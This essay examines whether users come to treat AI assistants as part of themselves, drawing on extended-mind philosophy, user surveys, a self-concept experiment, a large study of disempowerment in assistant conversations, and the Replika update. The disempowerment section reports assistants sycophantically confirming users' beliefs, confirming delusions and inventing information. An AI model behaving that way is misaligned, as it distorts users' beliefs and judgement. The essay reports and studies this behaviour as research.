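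*The reappearing tool* (Wheeler, 2018) traces the idea that skilled users stop noticing their tools to two philosophers. Martin Heidegger observed that a carpenter absorbed in hammering is not conscious of the hammer, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point about a blind person's cane. Wheeler adds the example of a device that turns camera images into vibrations on a blind person's skin. People who control the camera themselves usually soon stop feeling the vibrations and perceive the objects in front of them instead. A user can stop noticing the keyboard and the chat window in much the same way, but she can't stop noticing the answer, because she has to read it.

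An AI assistant doesn't provide the matching touch, sight and posture that produce a sense of ownership. If an assistant comes to seem part of its user, the cause is more likely to be a sense of agency, because people can feel agency over things outside their bodies.

### From autocomplete to agents

How well an assistant meets these conditions depends on what kind it is. Autocomplete comes closest to a handheld tool. It suggests a few words while the user is typing, and she accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. The suggestions arrive quickly, she keeps control of the sentence, and with practice she may hardly notice accepting them.

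In a chat, the grant writer asks, waits and reads, which is more like consulting a colleague. The resulting text can still be hard to classify as her work or the assistant's. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person steers from within and what an external process contributes. The term seems to fit a sentence in her application that she didn't plan but recognised at once as what she wanted to say.

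An assistant with long-term memory stores facts about its user and draws on earlier conversations. Like a diary, it can remind her of her own decisions and preferences, although she may never have read what it stored. If she lost the assistant, she would lose this record as well as a tool.

Agents that act alone fit the conditions least well. Suppose the grant writer asks an agent to find suitable funders and fill in their forms. It may work for hours and take steps she would never have thought of, so she has little reason to feel that she is taking them herself. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, distinguishes AI that normally operates independently of a user, such as a self-driving car, from other smart machines, such as many phone apps. Findings about tools apply better to autocomplete than to an agent, even when both run on the same model.

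### Where the comparison breaks down

The effects found in research on tools and prostheses depend on signals from the body. When a person holds a stick, for example, her brain can use what her hand feels to work out where the stick was touched. An assistant provides no comparable signals, so there is no reason to expect it to alter the body schema. A user who compares her assistant to an artificial limb may be describing her sense of self accurately, but experiments on arms and hands can't confirm that.

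Unlike a rake or a hook, an assistant can also make suggestions, disagree with its user, ask her questions and flatter her. She therefore has some reason to treat it as somebody else, a possibility that researchers who study simple tools have rarely had to consider.

Its mistakes are also harder to notice. Wheeler explains that when a tool malfunctions, it interrupts the work and its user becomes aware of it again. A false statement from an assistant need not interrupt anything, because it can be as clear and grammatical as a true one. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* warns that people may accept AI text without evaluating it enough because it is fluent and plausible. Asking the assistant how sure it is may not help. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly reported 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or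 not they were right, though those models are now old.

Finally, a prosthesis stays much the same until it wears out or its user goes to a clinic, but the company that runs an assistant can change it overnight for everyone. A user's habits may then produce different results, and she may not know why.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophy paper *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count when it happens outside. This argument doesn't depend on the body. The paper starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine turning a shape by 90 degrees, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the turning is part of how they solve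 the problem. If a brain implant did the same job, it would seem natural to call the process thinking.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

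One objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that nobody explains Inga's trip by saying she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. The extra step is equally unnecessary for Otto, who uses the notebook without thinking about it.

Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make the notebook a convincing example:

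- It is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

They regard the last as debatable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

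An assistant on a phone can meet the first two conditions. Brief outages don't matter much, because Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep either. Long outages might, and New Scientist reports that Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online AI are vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. The assistant mostly fails the past-endorsement condition, because most of its answers contain text the user has never seen. A long memory helps only when the assistant repeats something the user told it or approved.

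Clark and Chalmers also ask whether, if someone tampered with Otto's notebook, the new information would count as something he believes, and they leave the question open. Updating an AI assistant raises the same question. If information counts as a user's belief only once the user has endorsed it, then whatever the new model adds is not yet part of what the user believes.

Agents present another difficulty because the user doesn't start each search herself. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that answered questions using passages from 58 of Clark's publications, and asked whether this text had become an extension of the language model. In the familiar examples, the person whose mind is extended starts the process, as Otto does when he reaches for the notebook. In the chatbot, a separate app searched the publications and passed the results to the model.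 Smart thought this counted against calling the model extended, but his co-authors did not all agree that it mattered. The grant writer is in a similar position with an agent, because she starts the project but the agent decides when to search and what to read.

### Objections to the extended mind

Clark summarises two objections from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who are among the best-known critics of the argument. The first is that marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states do not depend on convention. The second is that human memory follows regular patterns, such as better recall of the most recent items on a list, and a single science is unlikely to cover both memory and notebooks. Clark answers that a person can solve a problem by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning is also a convention, and that processes within the brain may differ from one another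 as much as they differ from a notebook.

According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), "second wave" theorists hold that a tool can extend thinking by complementing the brain, even if it does something the brain doesn't. This view fits an assistant better than the comparison with memory in Otto's case, because an assistant does things memory can't, such as drafting grant applications. But it is less useful for predicting behaviour, because many helpful tools complement the brain and users treat them in very different ways.

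The four conditions are more useful here, even if Adams and Aizawa are right about the mind. They describe how a person treats something she relies on the way she relies on her memory, and researchers can check whether users treat an assistant that way.

### Automatic endorsement and checking

Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition to reconcile with oversight. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark explains that under it, a person does not usually scrutinise what she retrieves the way she would another person's opinion. He adds that Google on a phone fails this condition.

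*What 'Extended Me' Knows* (Clark, 2015) shows how deep the conflict is, starting from Duncan Pritchard's view that knowledge has to come from a person's own ability. Pritchard imagines a man, Temp, who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, but he doesn't know the temperature, because the credit belongs to the helper. He would do better if he understood why the thermometer could be trusted, or at least noticed when it couldn't.

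The difficulty for Clark is that people normally use their own memory without examining it in this way. If Otto keeps asking whether his notebook is reliable, he is treating it as an external object that needs careful handling. The more he does this, Clark writes, "the less it looks like part of Otto".

Margondai and colleagues apply the point to language models, arguing that people should not automatically endorse what a model tells them, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". They prefer the term "AI extenders", from a 2019 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, because it doesn't require automatic endorsement. The term also draws attention to the risks that users' skills will weaken, that they will become dependent on the system, and that someone will manipulate them through it.

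Another response is to add a safeguard to the conditions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology* describes a proposal by Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup that a person must also endorse the resource's reliability without circular reasoning. A user who believes Claude is reliable only because Claude says so would fail this test. Someone who compares a sample of its answers with other sources could pass, and then rely on similar answers without checking each one.

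Clark's own solution, in 2015, was that the checking can happen unconsciously. He drew on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will encounter and registers any mismatch. A user might then feel uneasy about an odd answer without having decided to check it. But a plausible mistake matches what the user expects, so it would produce no unease.

Clark has more recently asked users to be more deliberate. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises his 2025 article on generative AI, which argued that AI can in principle become part of a person's thinking, and that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical practices for making sure that the thinking they delegate helps them. By his reasoning in 2015, a user who does this consciously and constantly makes the assistant less a part of herself. The two positions are compatible if she checks mostly out of habit, or if endorsement is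 a matter of degree. For example, Inga might look up an address she only half remembers, and we would still consider her memory her own.

### Can people monitor a tool they don't notice?

The conflict would be less serious if a tool could be part of someone's mind while she was paying attention to it. Some philosophers hold that a person must stop noticing a tool before it can count as part of her mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject that requirement in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, and doubt that a person's experience of a tool can settle whether it belongs to her mind. Wheeler starts from that requirement and argues that designers of some AI tools should reconsider making them unnoticeable.

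Wheeler also separates two meanings of "transparent". A tool can be transparent because its user doesn't notice it or because she understands how it works, and either can be true without the other. A writer could therefore know a good deal about where Claude tends to go wrong and still not notice the tool as she uses it.

But a user can know about a weakness without watching for it at the right moment. Some users of the vibrating camera device can turn their attention back to the vibrations, but this takes effort, and they stop perceiving the objects while they do it. If assistants are similar, the grant writer can't easily think with Claude and examine Claude at the same time. She could still alternate, drafting freely in the morning and editing the draft sceptically in the afternoon.

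### Three hypotheses about users

A user might treat her assistant as part of herself, as a distinct tool that she has mastered, or as another person. Each hypothesis predicts something different about how she will respond to updates, withdrawal and criticism, and how she will check the assistant's work. More than one can be true of the same user. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can be part of another's mind, and give the example of the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife Nell remembered people's names for him. A user may also treat an assistant as a tool at work and as a friend at night.

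Updates to an assistant are likely to annoy anyone whose habits stop working. Someone who regards the assistant as part of herself will probably also feel that the company has interfered with her. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when an AI system is part of the environment in which a person thinks, she experiences constraints on it as constraints on her thinking. But the research on tools suggests that people can adapt quickly when a tool changes. A user who is no longer upset after a few days may have learned to use the changed tool, or she may have come to regard the new version as part of herself.

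The closest precedent for withdrawing an AI assistant is the removal of a brain implant. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses research participants who agree in advance to have an implant removed, but may later depend on it and experience it as part of themselves. One woman, whose implant predicted her seizures, described its removal against her will as losing "a part of me". Losing an assistant involves no surgery and usually leaves the user with alternatives, so the user's reaction should be milder. Distress alone would not show that users regarded the assistant as part of themselves, because people who simply depend on it or love it may be distressed too.

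Defensiveness about criticism is also ambiguous, since people defend their friends as well as themselves. To tell which a user is doing, researchers need to ask whom she thinks the critic has attacked. They also need to compare how she checks the assistant's work with how she checks her own ideas. Someone who edits her own drafts ruthlessly may edit the assistant's just as ruthlessly because she regards them as hers, so self-extension predicts equal scrutiny, not necessarily little scrutiny. Selective checking doesn't show whether she treats the assistant as a tool or a colleague, since both can earn trust on some subjects and lose it on others.

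In the table, "unique" marks a prediction that only one hypothesis makes.

| The user treats the assistant as | Updates | Withdrawal | Criticism | Checking of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the self | She feels that the company has interfered with her own thinking, even if the results improve (unique). | She feels that she has lost an ability of her own, even if another model can do the work (unique). | She takes criticism of the model as criticism of her own competence (unique). | She checks its answers about as carefully as she checks her own ideas (unique). |
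| A distinct, well-mastered tool | She complains while she relearns her habits, then judges the new version by its results. | She stops minding once a replacement does the work equally well (unique). | She treats the criticism as information about a product and takes no offence (unique). | She checks most carefully where experience has taught her that it fails. |
| Another person | She feels that someone she knew has changed, and misses the old warmth even if the work is as good (unique). | She grieves for that particular model and may worry about what happens to it (unique). | She defends the model out of loyalty, as she would defend a friend (unique). | She checks what it tells her as she would check a colleague, depending on how far she trusts it on the subject. |

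## Do users take AI assistants into their sense of self?

To test the three hypotheses, researchers first need to find users who regard an assistant as part of themselves. *AI-Mediated Self*, the October 2026 review of 102 papers, offers a scale that might help. It adapts the overlapping circles to AI and has four positions:

- Separated: the user treats the AI as a tool and doesn't consciously make its contributions part of her view of herself. Grammar checkers are an example.
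- Coordinated: she works with the AI as she would with a partner, for instance when brainstorming, but still knows who contributed what.
- Integrated: she knowingly uses its output in things that define her, such as a college application essay or an account of her own past.
- Merged: she can no longer tell her own thoughts from the AI's suggestions. This position also covers AI "clones" that act in a person's place.

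The reviewers searched 15 conference series and journals on human–computer interaction, found 325 records from 2013 to July 2025, and kept 102. They sorted these papers by the part AI played in them, and a paper could belong to several groups. AI was a collaborative partner in 88 papers, a tool that stays outside the self in 69, a "mirror" for private reflection in 54, and a representative that speaks or acts for the user in 24. The counts reflect what researchers in one field have built and studied, so the 24 papers on representatives don't mean that a quarter of users have one, let alone feel that it is part of them. The sorting also involved a good deal of interpretation. One author coded the full set after discussing doubtful cases with two colleagues, and the team did not calculate how often independent readers would have agreed.

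The scale may also be hard to use because it combines two questions, whether a user can tell her own contributions from the AI's and whether she counts the AI as part of who she is. The grant writer can point to every sentence that Claude wrote, which makes her "coordinated", but she also says that Claude is part of her, which sounds "integrated". Otto is hard to place for the same reason, since he knows that he is using a notebook.

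### What users say about AI that writes for them

In one of the reviewed papers, by Jeon and colleagues, people received messages from a simulation of their future selves, either as letters or through a chatbot. Participants described the letters as representing themselves, but often described the chatbot as a friend or counsellor. The two versions had much the same purpose, so the form of the exchange seems to matter. A chat assistant also takes turns with its user, so it is more like the version that participants often saw as someone else.

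When Mun and colleagues asked people about tools that reply to online hate, some participants wanted one that would "write a response EXACTLY LIKE I WOULD". The reviewers interpret this as treating the AI as an extension of one's own voice. But a politician may want a speechwriter to write just as she would without seeing the speechwriter as part of herself.

Using an AI assistant for personal work does not by itself make the assistant, or even the work, feel like one's own. In a study by Huang and colleagues, poets who worked with language models gave them little credit. The poets found the models rigid and repetitive, and said that working against this helped their own writing. Fitzsimons and colleagues studied American teenagers who used language models for college application essays, which are closely tied to identity. The resulting essays were less personally meaningful and represented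 the students less well. The students still thought that AI essays were of higher quality, and some lost confidence in their own abilities.

None of these remarks answers the question the interviewer asked one of the Swedish men with prosthetic arms: whether the arm was part of his self. Interviewers could ask people who have relied on one AI assistant every day for years whether the assistant is part of their self.

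### The survey of ChatGPT users

Godinho and colleagues used the IT identity questionnaire to ask 312 users about themselves. They recruited the respondents through social media and online forums in January and February 2025. The respondents' average age was 26, nearly two thirds were women, and 45 per cent were students. In the previous two weeks, a fifth had rarely used ChatGPT and a quarter had used it every day, so fewer than 80 people used it as often as the grant writer uses Claude.

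To find out what is associated with a strong IT identity, the researchers fitted a statistical model in which experiences with ChatGPT lead to identity, identity leads to behaviour, and behaviour leads to outcomes such as performance at work. Each link has a coefficient, which is how many standard deviations the second measure rises when the first rises by one standard deviation and the rest of the model stays fixed.

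People tended to identify more strongly with ChatGPT when they found it useful for work (0.27), enjoyed it (0.24) or used it across many parts of daily life (0.23). Neither confidence with computers nor satisfaction with ChatGPT reliably predicted identification. Godinho and colleagues suggest that people may identify with ChatGPT despite occasional bad answers. A simpler explanation is that satisfaction and enjoyment are highly correlated (0.78), so their effects are hard to separate in a model that includes both.

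Identity in turn predicted whether people intended to use more of ChatGPT's features (0.52) and to expand their use of it (0.59). These are the largest effects of identity in the study, but the researchers relied on statements such as "I will use ChatGPT for additional tasks" and did not observe what people did. People with a stronger identity were also somewhat less opposed to using ChatGPT (−0.21).

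It is doubtful that identity explains these intentions. Usefulness correlated with the two measures of use at 0.64 and 0.66, and the three parts of identity did no better, at 0.59 to 0.65. The model includes no direct link from usefulness to use, so any influence of usefulness has to appear as an effect of identity. Dependence also predicted use about as well as the feeling of connection did, so someone who relies on ChatGPT for her coursework and feels nothing about it could produce the same results as someone who regards it as part of herself.

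We can't tell from the survey whether people who identify with ChatGPT are more or less critical of what it tells them. The researchers infer that people can identify with ChatGPT and remain sceptical about its competence, because identity had almost no relation to what they call apathy (−0.03). But the three apathy statements are about not getting along with ChatGPT, not being interested in it and having trouble understanding it. None of them is about whether its answers are right.

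The link between identity and intended use was stronger among the 148 less frequent users than among the 164 frequent ones. If regular use gradually made ChatGPT part of the self, and this drove further use, one might expect the reverse. But frequent users may have less room to increase their use, and a one-time survey can't track how people change as they become frequent users.

### Does talking to a chatbot change how people describe themselves?

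In an experiment reported in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's views of their own personalities move towards the personality that a chatbot displays. Unlike a single survey, an experiment can show that an assistant changes something about its users. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, whose later withdrawal led users to protest.

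The 92 participants, all in the United States, first rated how well each of 20 traits described them, on a slider from 0 to 100 per cent. They then chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned half to personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterwards, everyone rated themselves again on the same traits.

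To measure the chatbot's personality, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. The distance between a person and the chatbot is the sum of the differences on all the traits:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Here, *s* is the person's rating of herself on a trait and *a* is the chatbot's rating, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Someone who differs from the chatbot by 20 percentage points on every trait has a distance of 4.

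In the group that discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or from about 21 points per trait to about 19. In the other group it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026). Because the personal group had moved towards the same chatbot, its members also became slightly more like one another. Most did not notice, and 33 of the 46 said that their view of themselves had not changed.

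People who had longer conversations moved further, but the correlation was only 0.245, so length accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Participants chose how long to talk, after a minimum of five minutes and ten turns, so those who were getting on well with the chatbot may have both stayed longer and changed more. Li and colleagues found that people who moved further also enjoyed the conversation more.

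The comparison between topics rules out that people simply answer differently the second time. It doesn't show that GPT-4o's personality caused the change, because that personality was the same for all participants. Twelve of the 20 traits are positive. Talking about their hopes for ten minutes might make people rate themselves more favourably, and if GPT-4o also rates itself favourably, they would appear to move towards it. Repeating the study with a gloomy chatbot would be a good test of this explanation. Li and colleagues recommend varying the chatbot's personality in future work and acknowledge that people may have moved towards a general stereotype of AI.

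If the chatbot's personality was the cause, the experiment shows that a chatbot can influence a person's self-concept, which is her view of what she is like. Self-extension is different, because it concerns what she counts as part of herself. People influence one another's self-concepts all the time. Li and colleagues modelled their experiment on research by Welker and colleagues, who found that two people's descriptions of themselves become more alike after a single conversation. But a woman who feels a little more cheerful after lunch with a cheerful colleague has not made the colleague part of herself. A person can also count something as part of herself without becoming more like it, as with the novelist's notebooks, which have no personality for her to copy.

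The participants never said whether they saw the chatbot as part of themselves. The closest questions were about "shared reality", such as whether "we shared the same thoughts and feelings about things" during the conversation. That wording describes the chatbot as a partner. The researchers also measured the change right after one conversation, and they don't know whether it lasts or builds up over months of use.

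### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment in what people write to an assistant in ordinary use. In their framework, disempowerment can happen when a person's beliefs about reality become inaccurate, her value judgements stop being her own, or her actions no longer fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she doesn't really believe they should come first. Or she might see the facts clearly and care about the forest, but lack time and submit a comment drafted by the assistant that misstates her position.

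A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make it more likely. Anthropic published the rates of severe cases in its summary of the study:

| What the models rated | What "severe" means | Share of conversations |
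|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user hands over moral judgement systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or in danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user has a strong bond and an identity enmeshed with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
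| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Milder cases were much more common. Across the mild, moderate and severe levels, about one conversation in 100 showed some attachment, and about the same share showed some dependency. But the mild level includes much ordinary behavior, such as pleasant routines (counted as attachment) and habitually checking the assistant (counted as dependency).

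About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. Users were rarely passive. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and the assistant answered when it could have asked what they thought. Sycophancy, here meaning enthusiastic agreement with what the user already believed, was the most common way the assistant could distort beliefs.

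The rates of severe cases are approximate. The researchers compared ratings by Claude Opus 4.5 with ratings by people, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of each other. But the scale has only four levels, and a "severe" rating from the model counts as agreeing with a "moderate" rating from a person. Severe cases are so rare that a few such disagreements could change the rate considerably.

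### Attachment and dependency in the conversations

The attachment figure is not a good count of self-extension because, although "severe" includes an enmeshed identity, the cases described mostly involve users who treat the AI as someone other than themselves. In the example of severe attachment, users had set up romantic relationships with the AI, with names, anniversaries and shared histories, and wrote files to preserve its identity from one conversation to the next. Across all moderate and severe cases, the AI most often served as a substitute for a therapist, and romantic partner was also a common role.

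Some of the dependency cases come closer to self-extension. The researchers' summary of one group includes the phrase "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and describes people who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. Someone who uses an assistant to organise her day because she can't do it herself uses it a little as Otto uses his notebook. But she may not regard it as part of herself, and people in this group were often distressed about losing access or running out of messages.

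We need to be careful with all such phrases because a language model wrote the summaries and, to protect privacy, used illustrative quotations instead of exact ones. The most striking lines about identity, including those about losing track of where the user ends and the AI begins, are examples from the scoring guide. Anthropic's summary misquotes one of them as "I don't know who I am with you" and presents it as something a person might say to Claude.

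The method would also miss many people who regard an assistant as part of themselves. Users have no particular reason to tell Claude that it is part of how they think. The first stage of screening removed purely technical conversations, so a programmer who has worked with Claude all year and thinks of it as part of her mind would probably not appear in the ratings. Finally, the researchers counted conversations without tracking individuals, so one person who consults the assistant compulsively could account for dozens of severe cases.

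A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, reported in December 2026, found no proof that people form true attachments to AI or develop a distinct addiction to it. Sharma and colleagues' figures are compatible with this, because a declaration of love in one transcript does not establish a lasting bond. The review also does not rule out self-extension, which requires neither love nor addiction.

### Changes over time and users' ratings

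Claude.ai keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share with amplifying factors also rose over that period.

The rates rose partly because people talked about riskier subjects more often, but they also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, although the rise took several months rather than happening all at once. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in an assistant. Or, as models improved, fewer people may have sent feedback about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the total. The researchers can't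 separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that people are becoming closer to their assistants.

In the same data, users approved of potentially disempowering conversations more often than average. Approval fell below the average when there were signs that a user had gone on to act against her own values or adopt a value judgement that wasn't hers. It stayed above the average when she had come to believe something false and acted on it. This makes sense, because a person who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, unlike a person who still holds a false belief.

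Developers often use such preferences to train a "preference model", which scores possible answers so that the assistant can learn to produce the ones people like. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of these models would give disempowering answers higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highly did not raise the share of disempowering ones much, as the raw ratings might have suggested it would, but it did not lower the share much either.

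These results concern approval, which users can give without seeing the assistant as part of themselves. Attachment and authority projection had the strongest links with signs of actual harm, but self-extension has no comparable figure because nobody rated it.

### How common is self-extension?

No study discussed here supports an estimate of the percentage of users who take AI assistants into their sense of self. The strongest form, in which a person feels she would not know who she was without her assistant, is probably rare. Even severe attachment appears in less than 0.1 per cent of Claude.ai conversations, and most of the examples involve love or emotional support. A weaker form, in which someone counts an assistant as part of how she thinks, is plausible for a sizeable minority of regular users. In the ChatGPT survey, the average score for feeling connected was 3.5 out of 7, and the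 scores varied enough that perhaps a third of respondents were above the midpoint. But people can feel connected to many things they don't regard as part of themselves, so a third is more likely to be too high than too low.

Better questions would be fairly easy to write. Researchers could ask users whether a description of how they think would be incomplete without the assistant, and ask separately about attachment, dependence and deference. They should also ask the same people about a search engine, a calendar and a close colleague. If users give their calendars similar scores, we learn little about AI in particular from a high score for Claude.

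## How do users react when the model is updated?

Someone who has worked with an assistant for a year knows roughly where she can rely on it. An update makes some of that knowledge out of date, even if the new model is better overall. So she may have good reason to complain about the update, whether or not she regards the assistant as part of herself.

### Why a better model can lead to worse work

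In an invented example, a user has 100 cases to decide, 80 of type A and 20 of type B. The old model gets every A case right and every B case wrong. She has learned this, so she accepts its answers on the A cases and decides the B cases herself, getting 90 per cent of them right. The developer then releases a model that gets 70 of the A cases and 15 of the B cases right, but she keeps her old habits.

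| | Type A (80 cases) | Type B (20 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| User with the old model | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| New model alone | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| User with the new model and her old habits | 70 | 18 | 88 |

The model's score has risen by 5, but the pair's score has fallen by 10. If she hears that the new model is better and starts accepting everything, the pair's score drops further, to 85.

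How far she can recover depends on whether she can recognise the ten A cases that the model now gets wrong. If they share a feature that sets them apart, she can learn to decide those herself, and her usual 90 per cent accuracy on them brings the total back to 97. If they look like all the others, the best she can do is decide every case herself, for a total of 90.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she doesn't know.

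To test this, the researchers hired online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not. Workers who accepted Marvin's label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin mislabelled, for example blue squares.

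Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might still fail on small blue squares but now get larger ones right. These workers did better than before. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. They did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent, and had to relearn its weaknesses before their scores settled.

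Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. In the invented example it is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. Real updates can score much lower, because standard training takes no account of what the previous model could do. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained another on 5,000. The second was more accurate overall but got right only 40 per cent of the cases that the first had got right.

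Relearning is probably harder with an AI assistant than with Marvin. Workers in the game found out after every round whether they had decided correctly, whereas a grant writer may wait months for a funder's decision and never learn which paragraph weakened her application. Her habits, such as how much background she puts in a request, are also hard to score. Users do learn subtle cues, though, such as how long a good answer takes. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new ChatGPT models, includes a complaint that GPT-5.1 was spending ten seconds on tasks that normally took a minute, and returning nonsense.

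We can't tell from posts like that one how much worse people's work became. To measure that, researchers would need to repeat the Marvin design with a language model. They would let people learn the model's weaknesses, change the model, and then score how well the person and the model perform together.

### Replika without erotic roleplay

The best-documented reaction to an update, which relearning does not explain, came from users of Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion with its own name, appearance and personality. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed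 erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth, who had been with his Replika companion, Lily Rose, for three years and had "married" her in the app. Early that February, she began to rebuff him. Seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported that Eugenia Kuyda, the company's chief executive, wrote that a common thread in users' stories was that "your Replika changed".

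De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After an update to Replika, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13 per cent (4 posts) to 0.65 per cent (63 posts). Negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after another update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can account for the change.

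The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 to having lost it altogether. But some of the anger was the kind that any company would face after removing a feature from a paid subscription. Many users had paid for the feature, and the number of posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

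Other reactions make sense only if users see the companion as someone else rather than as part of themselves. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes users who urged one another to be gentle with their Replikas and to reassure the chatbots that the scripted refusals were "not their fault".

Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, treat the episode as a case study and find conflicts between companionship and alienation, between the user's autonomy and the company's control, and between usefulness and ethics. According to Lai's (2026) summary of their evidence in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, users saw the change as equivalent to their companion's death, and felt betrayed as well as bereaved. Of these, the conflict over control could extend to an assistant used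 for work, since the company can also change the grant writer's Claude without asking her. A case study can't show how many users felt this way, and the people who post about an update are likely to be the ones it upset most.

### Experiments with imagined updates

To find out what causes the grief, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with people who used various companion apps. In one, 320 users imagined that the company had updated their companion that day. Some read that it thought and acted as before, while others read that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version. They all rated, out of 100, how much they would mourn and how much of its identity the companion had lost.

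When the companion turned cold, mourning averaged 51 without the option to return to the old version and 39 with it. When nothing had changed, mourning averaged 8 without the option and 16 with it. The researchers suggest that offering the old version may have made people suspect a hidden difference in the new one.

A second experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable:

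| Imagined update | Sense that its identity had changed | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 14 |
| It understands language and emotion much better | 46 | 21 |
| It can talk to over 8,000 other users at once, and is in love with over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

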